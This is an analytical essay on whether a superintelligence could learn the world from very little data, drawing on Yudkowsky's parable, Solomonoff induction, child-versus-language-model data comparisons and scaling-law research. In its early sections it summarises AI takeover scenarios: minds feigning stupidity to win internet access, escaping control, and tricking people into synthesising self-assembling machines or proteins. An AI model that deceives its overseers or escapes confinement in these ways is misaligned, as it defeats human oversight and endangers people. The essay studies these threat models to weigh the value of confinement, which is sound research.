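# Machine-learning sample efficiency as evidence on whether a superintelligence could learn the world from very little data

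## The claim that a superintelligence could learn the world from almost no data

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A child who can name a giraffe after one picture book has higher sample efficiency at that task than a program that needs ten thousand labelled photographs. The idea matters to the study of AI risk because some early writers assumed what is called the sparse-data premise, that a superintelligence (a machine that reasons far better than any human) could work out the world around it, including its makers, from very few observations.

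If the claim is true, cutting an AI off from the internet adds little safety, since a camera feed or a few lines of conversation would give it most of what it needs. If it is false, an AI trying to take control of the world must first read, watch and experiment, which takes time and may be noticed. Before about 2015, no learning system was general enough to provide much evidence on the question. Language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, have since provided evidence that seems to support both sides. They train on trillions of words before they become useful, but can then learn a new task from a handful of examples.

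### The flickering stars

The best-known statement of this claim is a parable, *That Alien Message*, published on 22 May 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140, so that potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change, with a single star each second growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The timing makes sense only as seen from Earth. Observers record the changes as a string of bits, one per second.

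They find its structure by counting. The bits fall into groups of 32, and neighbouring groups differ in only a few places. After about five hours the string starts roughly to repeat itself, at the 16,385th bit, which suggests a picture built from rows of 512 groups. A month and a half later the stars stop, having delivered 256 such rows. That makes 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. (A single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, holds more.)

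Then the civilisation thinks for ten years, and two theories survive. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a space of five dimensions, three of one kind and two of another. The other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by fixed local rules. To guard against theories that merely fit what everyone has already seen, teachers show gifted students the first 32 rows and have them predict the other 224. The first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to rule out the automaton theory. Physicists write equations for the moving objects, but have to make a major revision after the third grid, which carries information about acceleration. The fourth adds little, and from the fifth on, the grids look almost exactly as expected.

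Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. In the sentence people remember, he claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. Such a system holds many hypotheses at once and revises their probabilities with each observation. He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

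This claim is weaker than its reputation suggests. General relativity would be under direct consideration, but "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics, and considering a theory is far from having grounds to prefer it. A wiki summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes a more modest claim, that one or two frames could yield something like Galileo's law of falling bodies. Even that is odd, since two positions give a velocity but no acceleration. The apple example has since become the subject of its own dispute, and general relativity the target of a proposed test for models that know only what people knew in 1911. As a further hedge, Yudkowsky writes that he would like to say that no mind, superintelligent or otherwise, will ever come close to using its senses efficiently, and that he would bet on it, though not at extreme odds.

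Over millennia, the observers work out that the creatures in the grids are trying to teach them the word "rock", and conclude that their makers are not very intelligent. They also decide that Earth is a simulation running on the makers' computers. They pretend to be stupid, persuade the makers to give them internet access, read a few physics papers, and solve the makers' equivalent of protein folding. They then trick someone into mixing vials that arrive by post, which produces self-assembling machines, and the story ends badly for the makers. All of this takes three days for the makers and half a billion years for the observers.

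These observers bring a great deal of knowledge to the grids, which add only a little to it. They have calculus, vector spaces, cryptography, computers and centuries of physics, and they guess at the makers' psychology using an evolutionary science learned from a whole planet of organisms. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this objection. He argues that minds that had never seen three dimensions projected onto two would still think of the idea, because their mathematicians would have invented projections anyway. That may well be right, but it assumes a civilisation that has mathematicians.

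The observers also think very hard about each bit. If a million people worked on a grid for the ten years before the next one arrived, they would spend more than two person-years per bit. Data is scarce in the parable because the observers think so fast. If half a billion years inside correspond to three days outside, thought inside runs some 60 billion times faster, and the decade between two grids lasts about five thousandths of a second for the makers.

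### What the takeover scenarios assume

Other scenarios from the period rely on the sparse-data premise less than one might expect. Yudkowsky (2006) had already drafted a more sober treatment, published in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Its sample route to power resembles the end of the parable: an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and finds a person online who will combine the products. This AI has the internet, and through it the results of human science. It calculates a protein's behaviour from its sequence instead of spending years on experiments. That ability is related to learning from sparse data, but is not quite the same.

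Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these arguments to a wide public, uses the claim in some places but not in others. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on cognitive superpowers, lays out a takeover in four phases. Researchers build a "seed AI"; it becomes the main force behind its own improvement; it makes plans in secret, behaves nicely and escapes control if it needs to; finally, it acts in the open. None of these phases requires the AI to learn from very little data. Elsewhere Bostrom describes the internet's accumulated text as something an AI could absorb quickly once it could read well. He comes closer to the claim when he discusses keeping an AI ignorant as a safety measure. He doubts that this would contain a sufficiently superior mind, which might learn much from its own source code and circuitry, and might even deduce likely features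 of the world by assuming that simple worlds are more probable.

The claim that a superintelligence could learn the world from almost no data matters most in arguments about confinement, because an AI that has already reached the internet has plenty of data to learn from.

### How much one bit can teach

Yudkowsky grants that there is a theoretical limit to how much can be learned from a given amount of data. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose each hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and let p be the total probability of those that predict a 1. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates the hypotheses that predicted 0, which held 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates the others, which held p. The expected amount eliminated is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half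 when p is one half.

Each ideal bit halves the number of remaining hypotheses, so twenty can pick one out of about a million. The parable's first grid could in principle pick one out of 2^4,194,304, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. Yudkowsky is right that people who hear "there is a limit" tend to imagine a much tighter limit than this.

Real bits are seldom ideal, though. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and the grids are highly redundant. A bit also carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the learner considers possible. This second limit matters more for the takeover stories. Film of a falling apple constrains theories of gravity somewhat, but it may barely constrain theories of what the camera's owner wants. The counting argument puts an upper limit on how many hypotheses data could separate,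 but it doesn't establish whether the data separate the ones people care about.

### Solomonoff induction

The ideal Yudkowsky has in mind comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described a general method for predicting sequences. The method treats every computer program as a hypothesis and keeps those whose output begins with the bits seen so far. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight, and then predicts the next bit by weighted vote. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains 2^−ℓ as the chance of typing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. After ten zeros the method should favour another zero, because "print 0 forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then print ones".

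The length of the shortest program that generates an environment is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. (For an environment with chance in it, the program computes the probabilities.) Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), restates his main theorem. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the method gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. Add up the squares over the whole sequence, however long. The expected total stays below roughly

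K ln 2 / 2.

For an environment with K = 1,000 this comes to about 347.

The proof starts from the fact that the method's prediction is a mixture that includes the true program with some weight w, so the probability it gives to any string is at least w times the true one. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of the true program by at most log₂(1/w) bits. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states this as a constant limit on regret, which is one predictor's extra loss compared with another's. With w near 2^−K, this limit is about K bits, or K ln 2 in natural units, and a standard inequality limits the squared error to half of that.

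A predictor that gives a probability of 50% to a bit that is really certain makes a squared error of 0.25. A limit of 347 on the total squared error therefore allows nearly 1,400 such predictions, after which the predictor must be close to right almost always, for ever. That is a remarkable guarantee, but the theorem does not say when the errors will occur, and an environment may behave simply for a long time and then change. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the first thousand bits of an environment whose K is a thousand. In this theory, "little data" has to mean little compared with K.

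Nobody knows K for the world as a webcam shows it. A program that reproduces the film has to describe the apple, the light, the grass and the camera as well as the laws of physics. The argument is attractive because the laws alone look short.

Background knowledge can lower the limit on a learner's errors. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a sequence that repeats one complicated picture, with K of about a million. Before the learner has seen anything, the limit on its errors is on the order of a million. After it has seen the picture once, the shortest program for the rest of the sequence is tiny ("copy the picture again"), so the limit on future errors is much lower. That limit depends on the complexity of the environment given what the learner has already seen. Solomonoff makes the same point with the opposite case. A system that has answered many questions about algebra and suddenly faces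 linguistics will make large errors again, because a program that handles both subjects is much longer than a program for algebra.

### Why nobody can run it

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. Weighing the programs requires knowing which of them ever print the observed string, and no general procedure can distinguish programs that take a very long time to print it from programs that run forever without doing so. A search may keep finding shorter programs, but it can never establish that it has found the shortest. Hutter (2007) notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that K, the length of the shortest program, can be approached only from above. Because the error bound contains K, no algorithm can find the bound's best value, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

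No computable method can do nearly as well if that means learning every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a version of the argument for this, which comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can generate a sequence that the predictor will never learn. At each step, the program calculates which bit the predictor rates at fifty per cent or less and writes that bit down. Any real superintelligence, if it is a program, has blind spots of this kind. Whether they matter in practice is less clear, since the natural world is presumably not designed to defeat one particular machine.

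The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem for the premise. Program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes a "gruesome" machine on which ten zeros followed by ones is simpler than zeros for ever. After seeing ten zeros, a reasoner using that machine would expect a one. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, and the predictions of different machines converge with enough data. But their early predictions, which the sparse-data premise is about, can still disagree.

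Rathmanner and Hutter reply that a natural machine would have no such quirks, and that the constant between natural machines should be small. They admit that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists. Neth adds that defenders appeal to convergence to answer the charge of arbitrariness, and to computable approximations to answer the charge of uncomputability, but computable approximations do not always converge. The theory shows that very efficient learning is conceivable, but it does not provide an efficient learner.

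### Three readings of the premise

The sparse-data premise runs together three claims that need different evidence.

On the limit reading, the claim is about what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation could infer. Solomonoff's theorem supports this claim if the observations are relevant to the question and the reference machine is sensible. No experiment on an existing AI system can refute it, because no existing system is an ideal reasoner.

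The blank-start reading is that a real system with finite computing power, starting with almost no knowledge, could work out physics from a few frames. Experience with building learning machines is directly relevant to this claim, and so is experience with raising children, if used with care.

The trained-mind reading concerns a real system that already knows a great deal and encounters a few new facts. Examples include a detective who infers a stranger's profession from a sleeve and a physicist who sees what one anomalous measurement implies. The amount of new data such a mind needs is separate from the amount it took to form the mind.

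The parable shifts between the two, with a formal argument about the ideal reasoner and a plot about a trained civilisation. Its most famous sentence describes a machine with a webcam, and because Yudkowsky does not specify what the machine already knows, many readers will imagine one that knows nothing. The story gives no support to the claim that such a machine could learn the world from almost no data.

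### The vocabulary of machine learning

Most evidence on the blank-start and trained-mind readings comes from neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters. Training changes them in small steps to improve the output, and no programmer writes the resulting rules by hand.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An uncommon word may take several tokens, so a text usually has more tokens than words. This matters when comparing the amount of text used to train a model with the amount a person reads.

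Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Later stages use far less data and turn the result into something like an assistant. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest text it trained on.

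Loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. It is usually calculated from the probability the model gave to each token that appears. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, and a token given one chance in 1,024 has a loss of ten. The same quantity appears in the proof of Solomonoff's bound. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the number of parameters and the amount of data. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how far increasing either would lower the loss.

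A learner's prior is what it assumes before it sees the data, whether the assumption was inherited, built in or learned earlier. Its inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on when several fit the data. Most people shown 2, 4, 6 continue with 8, although infinitely many rules fit those numbers. Sterkenburg recalls the standard lesson that every learning algorithm needs such biases, and that a bias that helps in some circumstances hurts in others.

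In-context learning happens after training. A user puts a few examples in the prompt, the text given to the model, and the model continues the pattern. For example, it may translate using a new word list in the prompt. The model's parameters do not change, so nothing from the examples carries over to a new conversation unless they are included again.

Li and Teng (2026) connect these terms to the theory in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If a model trained on sequences from many different tasks reaches the lowest possible average loss, its predictions must match those of a Bayesian mixture, which weighs each task by its share of the training and by how well it fits the prompt so far. The error on any one task grows only with log(1/w), where w is that task's prior weight. For a task with a weight of one in a thousand, the model incurs about ten bits of surprise before it identifies the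 task. A blank learner that must find an environment with K = 1,000 among all programs may incur about a thousand bits. On this account, pretraining gives the model a better prior, but the pretraining itself requires data.

Actual training stops short of the optimum, leaving an excess loss that Li and Teng call η. They calculate that the extra prediction error stays proportional to η when averaged over tasks in their training proportions, but can reach the order of η × 2^K in a particular environment. Their construction uses an imperfect model that guesses at random for a long stretch after an opening sequence that is very rare in training. The guessing barely affects the average error, but it happens every time in an environment that always begins with that sequence. With η at a thousandth of a bit and K at only 30, η × 2^K is about a million. A model with an excellent average loss might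 therefore learn familiar kinds of task from almost no data and still make large prediction errors in a world unlike those it trained on.

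## What a child hears and what a language model reads

People who call AI a slow learner are usually thinking of word counts. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough limits on how many words a person hears and reads. A child in a talkative home hears up to about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. Reading two or three books a week adds at least ten million a year, which brings a well-read 20-year-old to about 400 million. Where adults talk little, a child hears closer to 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by five and about 30 million by twenty. The often-quoted figure of 100 million words by age 12 is towards the top of the range, since Frank's monthly rates give between 14 and 144 million at that age.

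A child is unlikely to hear many more than 105 million words by their fourth birthday. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web essay hosted by Wellesley College's computer science department, reaches that figure by supposing that an adult talks at 100 words a minute for twelve hours every day.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes about 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions by his estimate. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. His phrase "close to a million fold" would need almost 200 trillion. (He treats a word as one token, which hardly matters at this scale.)

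Many companies keep their token counts secret, so the top of Patel's range is partly guesswork. The research group Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025. DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *LongCat-2.0*, which describes another open model from 2026, reports more than 35 trillion. These three figures are 160,000 to 180,000 times Patel's human figure. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that is more than six times its entry for the smaller model OpenAI released the same day, and it may well be an estimate.

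The gap was smaller in 2018. The same table lists about a billion words for GPT-1, only five times what Patel's adult has encountered. But GPT-1 could do very little, and later models improved largely by training on more text.

### The price of one more skill

A count of pretraining tokens describes a learner that starts from almost nothing. Patel argues that models remain poor learners even after pretraining, which bears on the trained-mind reading. He points to firms such as Mercor and Surge, which produce training material by recruiting Word specialists to convert old documents, lawyers to draft realistic securities filings and consultants to write up market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming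 language. Models also need more practice. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, the model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook exercise once or twice.

Patel also thinks that better data, more than better learning, explains most recent progress. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that this short gap suggests the progress came from data, because rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers through its public interface but can't copy training methods that way. However, rivals can also learn training methods by reading published research and hiring each other's staff.

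The hundreds of experts are harder to interpret than the token counts. Job listings show how much data companies buy, but nobody has reported the minimum that would be enough. A company with millions of customers will pay a great deal to remove the last few failures in a hundred, whereas a programmer who has "picked up" a language in a week still makes plenty of mistakes. Training on this data also changes the model's parameters permanently, so Patel's evidence does not apply to in-context learning.

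Patel's driving example mixes early and late learning. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even after adding the sixteen years of life before that, perhaps 93,000 waking hours, Patel puts the total at least three or four orders of magnitude below what Waymo and Tesla have needed. Their total would then be roughly 100 million to a billion hours. But car companies record whatever their fleets drive, whether the software needs it or not. The driving network also has to run on a computer inside the car, which keeps it small, and small networks need more data. His robot example has fewer of these complications. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots that do complex, open-ended work.

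### Evolution as earlier training

The comparison may be unfair because people are not beginners at birth. Frank reports that some researchers think infants are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, while others think the brain's architecture merely leads it to such ideas quickly. Either way, part of the training happened during evolution, so a fair count of human data would include the experience of a great many ancestors.

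The genome limits how much of that experience evolution could pass on. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store. The total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte per letter.) *AI Learning Efficiency* puts the genome at about 700 megabytes and compares it with the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which takes up about 12 gigabytes of memory. The genome must also specify organs other than the brain. It can't contain any English, because genes do not vary with the language a child grows up speaking.

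A newborn therefore carries nothing like a pretrained language model. It could still inherit a good learning procedure, because such a procedure can be far shorter than the knowledge it produces. The code that trains a language model, for example, is tiny compared with the trained model's parameters. Patel accepts this. He suspects that evolution found good settings for the brain's learning and good goals for it to pursue, and that experience fills in the equivalent of the parameters. A short prior can also save an enormous amount of data by ruling out whole families of wrong explanations. In any case, six billion bits is about 1,400 times the size of the first grid in Yudkowsky's parable.

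Some of the human advantage seems to come from prior assumptions, since people learn a video game far more slowly when experimenters disguise its familiar objects. These experiments cannot show how many of those assumptions players inherited and how many they learned as toddlers. Patel also argues that evolution might explain why pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but not why a pretrained model then needs so much training for each additional skill.

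### Sight and sound

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. A child who hears the word "heavy" has tried to lift things, but a language model has to infer the meaning mostly from the words that appear around it.

Estimates of how much data the senses supply vary widely. Patel puts a whole childhood, senses included, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is 100 billion, Qwen3's training text, at 36 trillion tokens, is 360 times as large. But physiologists who recorded from guinea-pig retinas estimate that a human eye sends the brain around ten million bits a second. Eighteen years of 16-hour days contain about 380 million seconds, so one eye would send 3.8 × 10^15 bits. At two bytes per token, Qwen3's training text is 5.8 × 10^14 bits. By this count, the child has received over six times as much data as the model.

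The two estimates differ by a factor of more than two thousand. Researchers have no agreed way to convert a second of sight into tokens, and most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier. Models also no longer learn from text alone. Moonshot trained the model described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

Patel answers without using the conversion. Blind people and deaf people lack a large part of this stream but reason as well as anyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Losing sight does not do great damage to general intelligence, though it ought to if the quantity of sensory data made people clever.

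That seems to rule out the extra data from vision as the explanation for human learning. Language may still be easier to learn when some words connect to things outside language, a weaker idea that Frank discusses in terms of "grounding". A blind child still handles cups, falls over and gets hungry, and a modest amount of such contact might be enough.

### Asking and being taught

Much of what a child hears is said directly to the child, in simplified sentences, about something the child and the speaker can both see. The child can also reply. A model in pretraining has no control over the order of the text it receives and no way to get any of it explained.

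A learner that chooses its own data can need far fewer examples than one that doesn't. Suppose there is a hidden cutoff between one and a million, and every number above it is labelled "high". A learner that can ask about any number can halve the remaining range with each question and find the cutoff in twenty questions. A learner that receives random numbers with correct labels can't be sure of the cutoff until it has seen the numbers on either side of it, which takes about 1.5 million examples on average. Few real problems are this simple, but the example shows that the way data arrives could in principle create a 75,000-fold gap between learners that reason equally well.

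Frank suggests that interaction may already have helped models, since products like ChatGPT became good at conversation after training on human feedback. But children in homes with little talk get less of this kind of teaching, and Frank notes that they still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Reinforcement learning also lets models act and see the results, yet Patel counts thousands of attempts per problem at this stage. Acting on the world helps most when the learner picks informative actions, and a model does little of that when it repeats one exercise a thousand times.

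### A bigger brain

Large networks learn more from each token than small ones, and the brain is very large. Patel assumes it has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Kimi (2026) reports that its open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is only a guess, the brain is about 36 times larger than Kimi K3.

How much data could size save? The usual starting point is a scaling law from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

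L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not completely predictable. The second term is the penalty for using a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. The group then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which was four times larger and was trained with the same amount of computation on far less text. The formula is now named after Chinchilla.

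Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model must read less. A "compute-optimal" model strikes the best balance. At that point, making the model one per cent larger and the data one per cent smaller leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The size penalty is then β/α times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now give the model infinitely many parameters. The size penalty vanishes, and the data penalty can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started. Because the data penalty varies as 1/D^β, the number of tokens can fall by a factor of

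(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5. It doesn't depend on A, B or D, so it is the same for a compute-optimal model of any size. Patel, who uses this argument, rounds it to ten. If the original model needed 100,000 times as much text as a person, an infinitely large one would still need more than 10,000 times as much.

The exponents were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and could not reproduce the fit. The original group had averaged the fitting errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, so the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. One sign of a problem was that the published formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter,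 although the group had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected formula agrees with the 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts the correction and finds the practical advice sound.

A deeper problem is that the formula adds the two penalties as if they were independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that they interact, and that the additive formula is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. The brain is in the first situation. The paper's replacement formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k, estimated at 0.31 to 0.45 on the two main sets of training runs. Whatever k is, two models still have equal loss whenever these sums are equal, so the same expression gives the saving and only the exponents differ.

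| Fit | α | β | Reduction in data with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |

The brain is finite in size. With the 2024 exponents, a model 36 times the size of a compute-optimal one would need about 4.6 times less data.

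Many current models, however, are far from compute-optimal. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the formula advises, because a small model costs less to run afterwards. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026) has 30 billion parameters and trained on over 20 trillion tokens, or more than 600 per parameter. Nearly all of its remaining penalty comes from its size, so enlarging it would save much more data. The 2024 formula puts the saving at about 75-fold with unlimited parameters, or several hundred-fold if one counts only the 3 billion parameters that are active for any one token. Both figures extrapolate well beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. Still, part of the gap between models and people reflects a commercial decision to use more data in order to save on computation. Even a saving of several hundred-fold would leave this model needing hundreds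 of times more text than a person.

So size explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it, unless brains are efficient for a reason the formula leaves out. Nobody has tested the formula on a network with 100 trillion parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. The formula also describes only the training method that produced its data points, and other methods can need less data, though they usually take more computation.

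### What the loss leaves out

All of these calculations hold loss constant, which may be the wrong basis for comparison. Commenters on Patel's essay pointed out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token. No amount of reading would bring a person to the model's level on that test, so it makes no sense to ask how much less data the person needs to reach it. Children learn to talk, to get what they want and to understand what others mean, while a language model acquires similar abilities as a by-product of learning to predict tokens, which is a different and in some ways harder task.

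Another commenter objected that ability does not improve smoothly as loss falls. A modest improvement in loss might push a model past a threshold beyond which it learns new tasks from far fewer examples. If so, the saving could be much more than sevenfold for the abilities people care about. This is possible, but it is a hope about larger models, while Patel's figures describe what existing models have needed.

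Frank also worries that researchers tend to give models complicated reasoning problems and children simple games with plenty of help, which makes the children look better. He doubts that fairer tests would close the gap, because adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having encountered only a tiny fraction as much language.

The ratio also partly reflects a difference in breadth. The trillions of tokens cover law, chemistry, dozens of languages and a large share of the world's public computer code, and nobody learns all of that from 200 million words. Some of the extra data therefore goes toward knowledge that no single person has. It is hard to say how much, since nobody has trained a frontier model to know only what one adult knows.

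### Children, models and the three readings

The gap between children and language models has little bearing on the limit reading. A child learns so much more from each word than a language model does that today's training methods must be far from the best possible. But no one knows how much better than a child a learner could do, and an ideal reasoner might be as far beyond people as people are beyond the models.

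Both sides of the comparison count against the blank-start reading. A language model begins with random parameters, about as close to a blank start as any capable system gets, and needs trillions of tokens. A person manages with 200 million or fewer, but has a brain that evolution shaped and adults who explain things, and takes most of two decades. By age two, a child has been awake for about 30 million seconds, whereas three webcam frames last about a tenth of a second. The child has learned a great deal about what falls and what breaks, but has no theory of gravity.

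Human learning is better evidence for the trained-mind reading. A ten-year-old can learn a new board game from a few minutes of explanation because they have already spent ten years learning other things. Patel's hundreds of experts suggest that pretraining prepares a model less well to learn a lasting new skill than childhood and schooling prepare a person.

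## Training language models on a small fixed text

The observers in Yudkowsky's parable had very little data and ten years to think about each grid. Companies that train language models, by contrast, have had plenty of text but expensive computation, so it has usually made more sense to train a model on new text than to repeat the same text. Their token counts may therefore be weak evidence of how much a machine could learn from a small text if computation were free.

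Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Their reason was practical, since web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with as much computation as they found useful. That amount of text happens to match Patel's estimate of how much language a person hears and reads by adulthood.

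### Why rereading stops helping

Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a text of 200 million tokens suits a model of about 10 million parameters, trained on the text once. If more computation is available, the obvious steps are to make the model bigger and to train it for more epochs, or complete passes through the text. Both lower the loss on unseen text at first, but past some point they raise it. In the Stanford group's runs, a model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many epochs, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

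Training a language model repeatedly on a small fixed text can cause overfitting. On the first pass every sentence is new, so the model can predict it only by having learned something general. By the tenth pass the model can also lower its training loss by remembering the sentence, and a model with more parameters than tokens has plenty of room to do so. It also remembers accidents, such as a surname that happened to follow a particular phrase, and these lead to confident wrong guesses on new text. In an earlier scaling law for repeated data, from Muennighoff and colleagues, loss falls with every extra epoch, but they removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting it.

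The remedy is weight decay, an old technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A pattern that appears in thousands of sentences keeps pushing the relevant parameters away from zero, while a coincidence in one sentence does so only once per epoch, so its effect mostly fades. Developers commonly set the strength of weight decay to 0.1, a habit that goes back to GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting rose with model size, from 0.8 at 150 million parameters to 3.2 for the two largest models, about thirty times the usual value.

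With decay tuned in this way, bigger models were always better. The loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. (These losses use natural logarithms, so one bit is about 0.69.) The best model under the standard recipe had reached 3.75. The new limit, or asymptote, of 3.43 is what the formula predicts for a single model of unlimited size.

At 1.4 billion parameters, the formula already gives a loss within 0.04 of the limit. A network with 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in Patel's estimate of the brain, would therefore reduce the loss by at most another 0.04. This is a wild extrapolation from four model sizes, but it is some evidence against the idea that size alone explains how people learn from so few words, at least if the network trains in the ordinary way.

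### Averaging separate models

The group improved its results further by training several models, together called an ensemble, on the same text and averaging their predictions. The models differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they receive the text.

Ensembling helps in part because the members make different mistakes, which partly cancel. In the experiments, the excess loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/K for K members, the rate at which averaging reduces independent random errors. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that members can learn different clues from the same text. Text often contains several clues to the same answer. For example, a reader can recognise a recipe by its ingredients or its layout. A model that has learned one sufficient clue gains little from learning the other, but a second model may happen to learn the other first, and the average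 uses both.

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. An unlimited number of them would reach 3.34. Ensembles work best when their members are somewhat overfitted, with more epochs and weaker weight decay than would suit a single model, presumably because averaging removes much of the damage. Retuning the members this way lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. Letting both the size and the number of models grow without limit would lower it to 3.17.

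The exchange rate between computation and data is steep. The largest ensemble had five members of 1.4 billion parameters. If each made 16 passes, as the group's rule for ensemble settings implies, training took about 11,000 times the computation of a 10-million-parameter model that reads the text once. (That is 140 times the parameters, 16 times the passes and 5 times the models.)

Running such an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but a small model can be trained to keep much of its advantage. The group had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. The group also trained a new model on the original text mixed with text generated by a single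 model of the same size. The result was about as good as the limit for single models of any size, even though the process had added no new information about the world. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the parable, in which the civilisation goes over the same grid again and learns more from it.

### A fivefold saving

Kim and colleagues converted each loss into an amount of data by estimating how many tokens the standard recipe would need to reach it. By this measure, a single regularised model of unlimited size is 2.29 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe, and the limit for ensembles is 5.17 times as efficient. At the ensemble limit, the 200 million tokens give the loss that the standard recipe would reach with slightly more than a billion, roughly the amount GPT-1 was trained on in 2018.

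About three quarters of that saving was measured directly. An actual ensemble of five models gave a 3.75-fold saving, without extrapolating to larger models or more of them. Abilities improved too, with the best ensemble beating the best unregularised model by an average of 9% on three easy tests of science questions and physical common sense. The group chose its methods before looking at any benchmark, so it could not have tuned them to the tests.

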